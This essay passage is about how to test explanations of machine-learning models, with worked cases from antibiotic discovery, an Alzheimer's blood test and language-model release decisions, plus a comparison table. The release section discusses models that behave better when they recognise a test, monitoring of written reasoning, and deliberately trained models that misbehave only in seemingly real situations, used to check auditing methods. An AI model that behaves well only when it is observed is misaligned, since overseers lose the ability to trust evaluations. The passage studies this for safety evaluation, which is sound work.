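Felix Wong and colleagues (2023) tested a model's explanations in the laboratory in *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*. They measured the effects of 39,312 compounds on bacteria and human cells, trained neural networks on the results, and used the networks to predict the effects of about 12 million more. They then searched for rationales, the parts of a molecule that accounted for its high predicted activity. They tested 283 compounds and found that active ones were more common in the groups identified from the rationales. One group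 worked against drug-resistant bacteria and reduced infections in mice.

The mouse experiments are evidence about the compounds, whether or not the rationales described the networks correctly. Judging the explanation method requires comparing compounds chosen with rationales to compounds chosen by predicted activity alone. If 20 of 100 compounds work in the first group and 15 of 100 in the second, the rationales added at most five discoveries, and chance could account for a difference that small. This comparison is impossible when researchers report only the successful hypotheses.

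A more recent case shows the gap between finding a signal and explaining it. In January 2026, Goodfire, an interpretability company, and the biotechnology company Prima Mente examined a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in blood. They reported that the model relied heavily on the fragments' lengths, which suggested a new kind of marker for the disease. They then built a simpler classifier from this signal and tested it on a separate group of patients.

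A result that holds in a second group is less likely to be an accident of the first, but it does not establish why the DNA fragments differ in length. The disease might change how DNA breaks down, but the time between drawing and processing blood can also affect the fragments. If clinics handled patients' samples differently from those of healthy volunteers, a model could detect the handling instead of the disease. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could collect new samples from both groups under one protocol and process them without knowing who has the disease. Even then, a real difference could be a consequence of Alzheimer's that is useful for diagnosis but not as a target for treatment.

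### Language models before release

Before releasing a general-purpose language model, a developer has to decide whether it is safe enough and what safeguards it needs. The readers are the developer's researchers and outside evaluators. They are experts, but their question is the least specified of the four, because people will use the model for tasks nobody has listed. They mainly want to know whether a model that behaves well in tests will continue to do so after release.

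The simplest approach is to read the model's written reasoning, as OpenAI did when it tested GPT-6 Astra with planted cues. Written reasoning gives a monitor less information when the model can do more without it, so the same assessment should also include the UK AI Security Institute's test of Astra without written reasoning.

Researchers can also intervene on a model's activations to test whether it behaves better when it recognises a test than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes one such attempt. Researchers looked for activity inside the model associated with recognising artificial situations, suppressed it, and repeated tests of harmful behaviour. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests, which suggests that recognising the test had improved its results.

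This evidence is more directly relevant to the release decision than a label on an internal feature, but it needs a control. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of tests normally and in 8% when the suspected activity is suppressed. If an equally large change in an unrelated direction raises the rate to 7%, the increase may be due to the intervention damaging the model. If the unrelated change raises the rate only to 3%, it is much more plausible that the model normally behaves better because it recognises the test.

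Finding no change would be only weak reassurance, since the researchers may have suppressed the wrong activity. They can estimate how often this happens by training models to misbehave only when a situation seems real and checking whether the method exposes them. Success can't be assumed even in these tests, because some tools that read or alter activations made the auditing agent in AuditBench less successful. Outside evaluators can repeat such experiments only if the developer gives them access to the model's activations, which an ordinary chat service does not provide.

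The table compares the four applications by the factors Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed. It also lists the decision at stake in each application and the evidence that would best support that decision.

| | Credit refusal | Medicine | Science | Language model before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Applicant; sometimes a regulator or court | Clinician in use; developer and hospital beforehand | Researcher | Developer's researchers and outside evaluators |
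| Decision | Correct, contest or reapply | Treat or move a patient; adopt the system | Which experiment to run | Whether to release, and with what safeguards |
| Scope | One decision; the whole model when checking for bias | One patient in use; the whole model in validation | Usually a general pattern | Behaviour across many uses |
| Left unspecified | What counts as a principal reason | Conditions missing from past records | What causes the pattern | Uses and failures nobody has listed |
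| Time | Days or weeks | Seconds or minutes in use; months beforehand | Days to years | Limited by the release schedule |
| Main quality | Faithfulness, with fairness checked separately | Generalisability and appropriate reliance | Causality | Generalisability beyond the tests |
| Test that counts | Correct the named factors and rerun the model; compare approval rates between groups | Compare patients' outcomes with and without the system | Controlled experiment, with a comparison group chosen without explanations | Intervention with a control, on models with known hidden faults as well as the new one |
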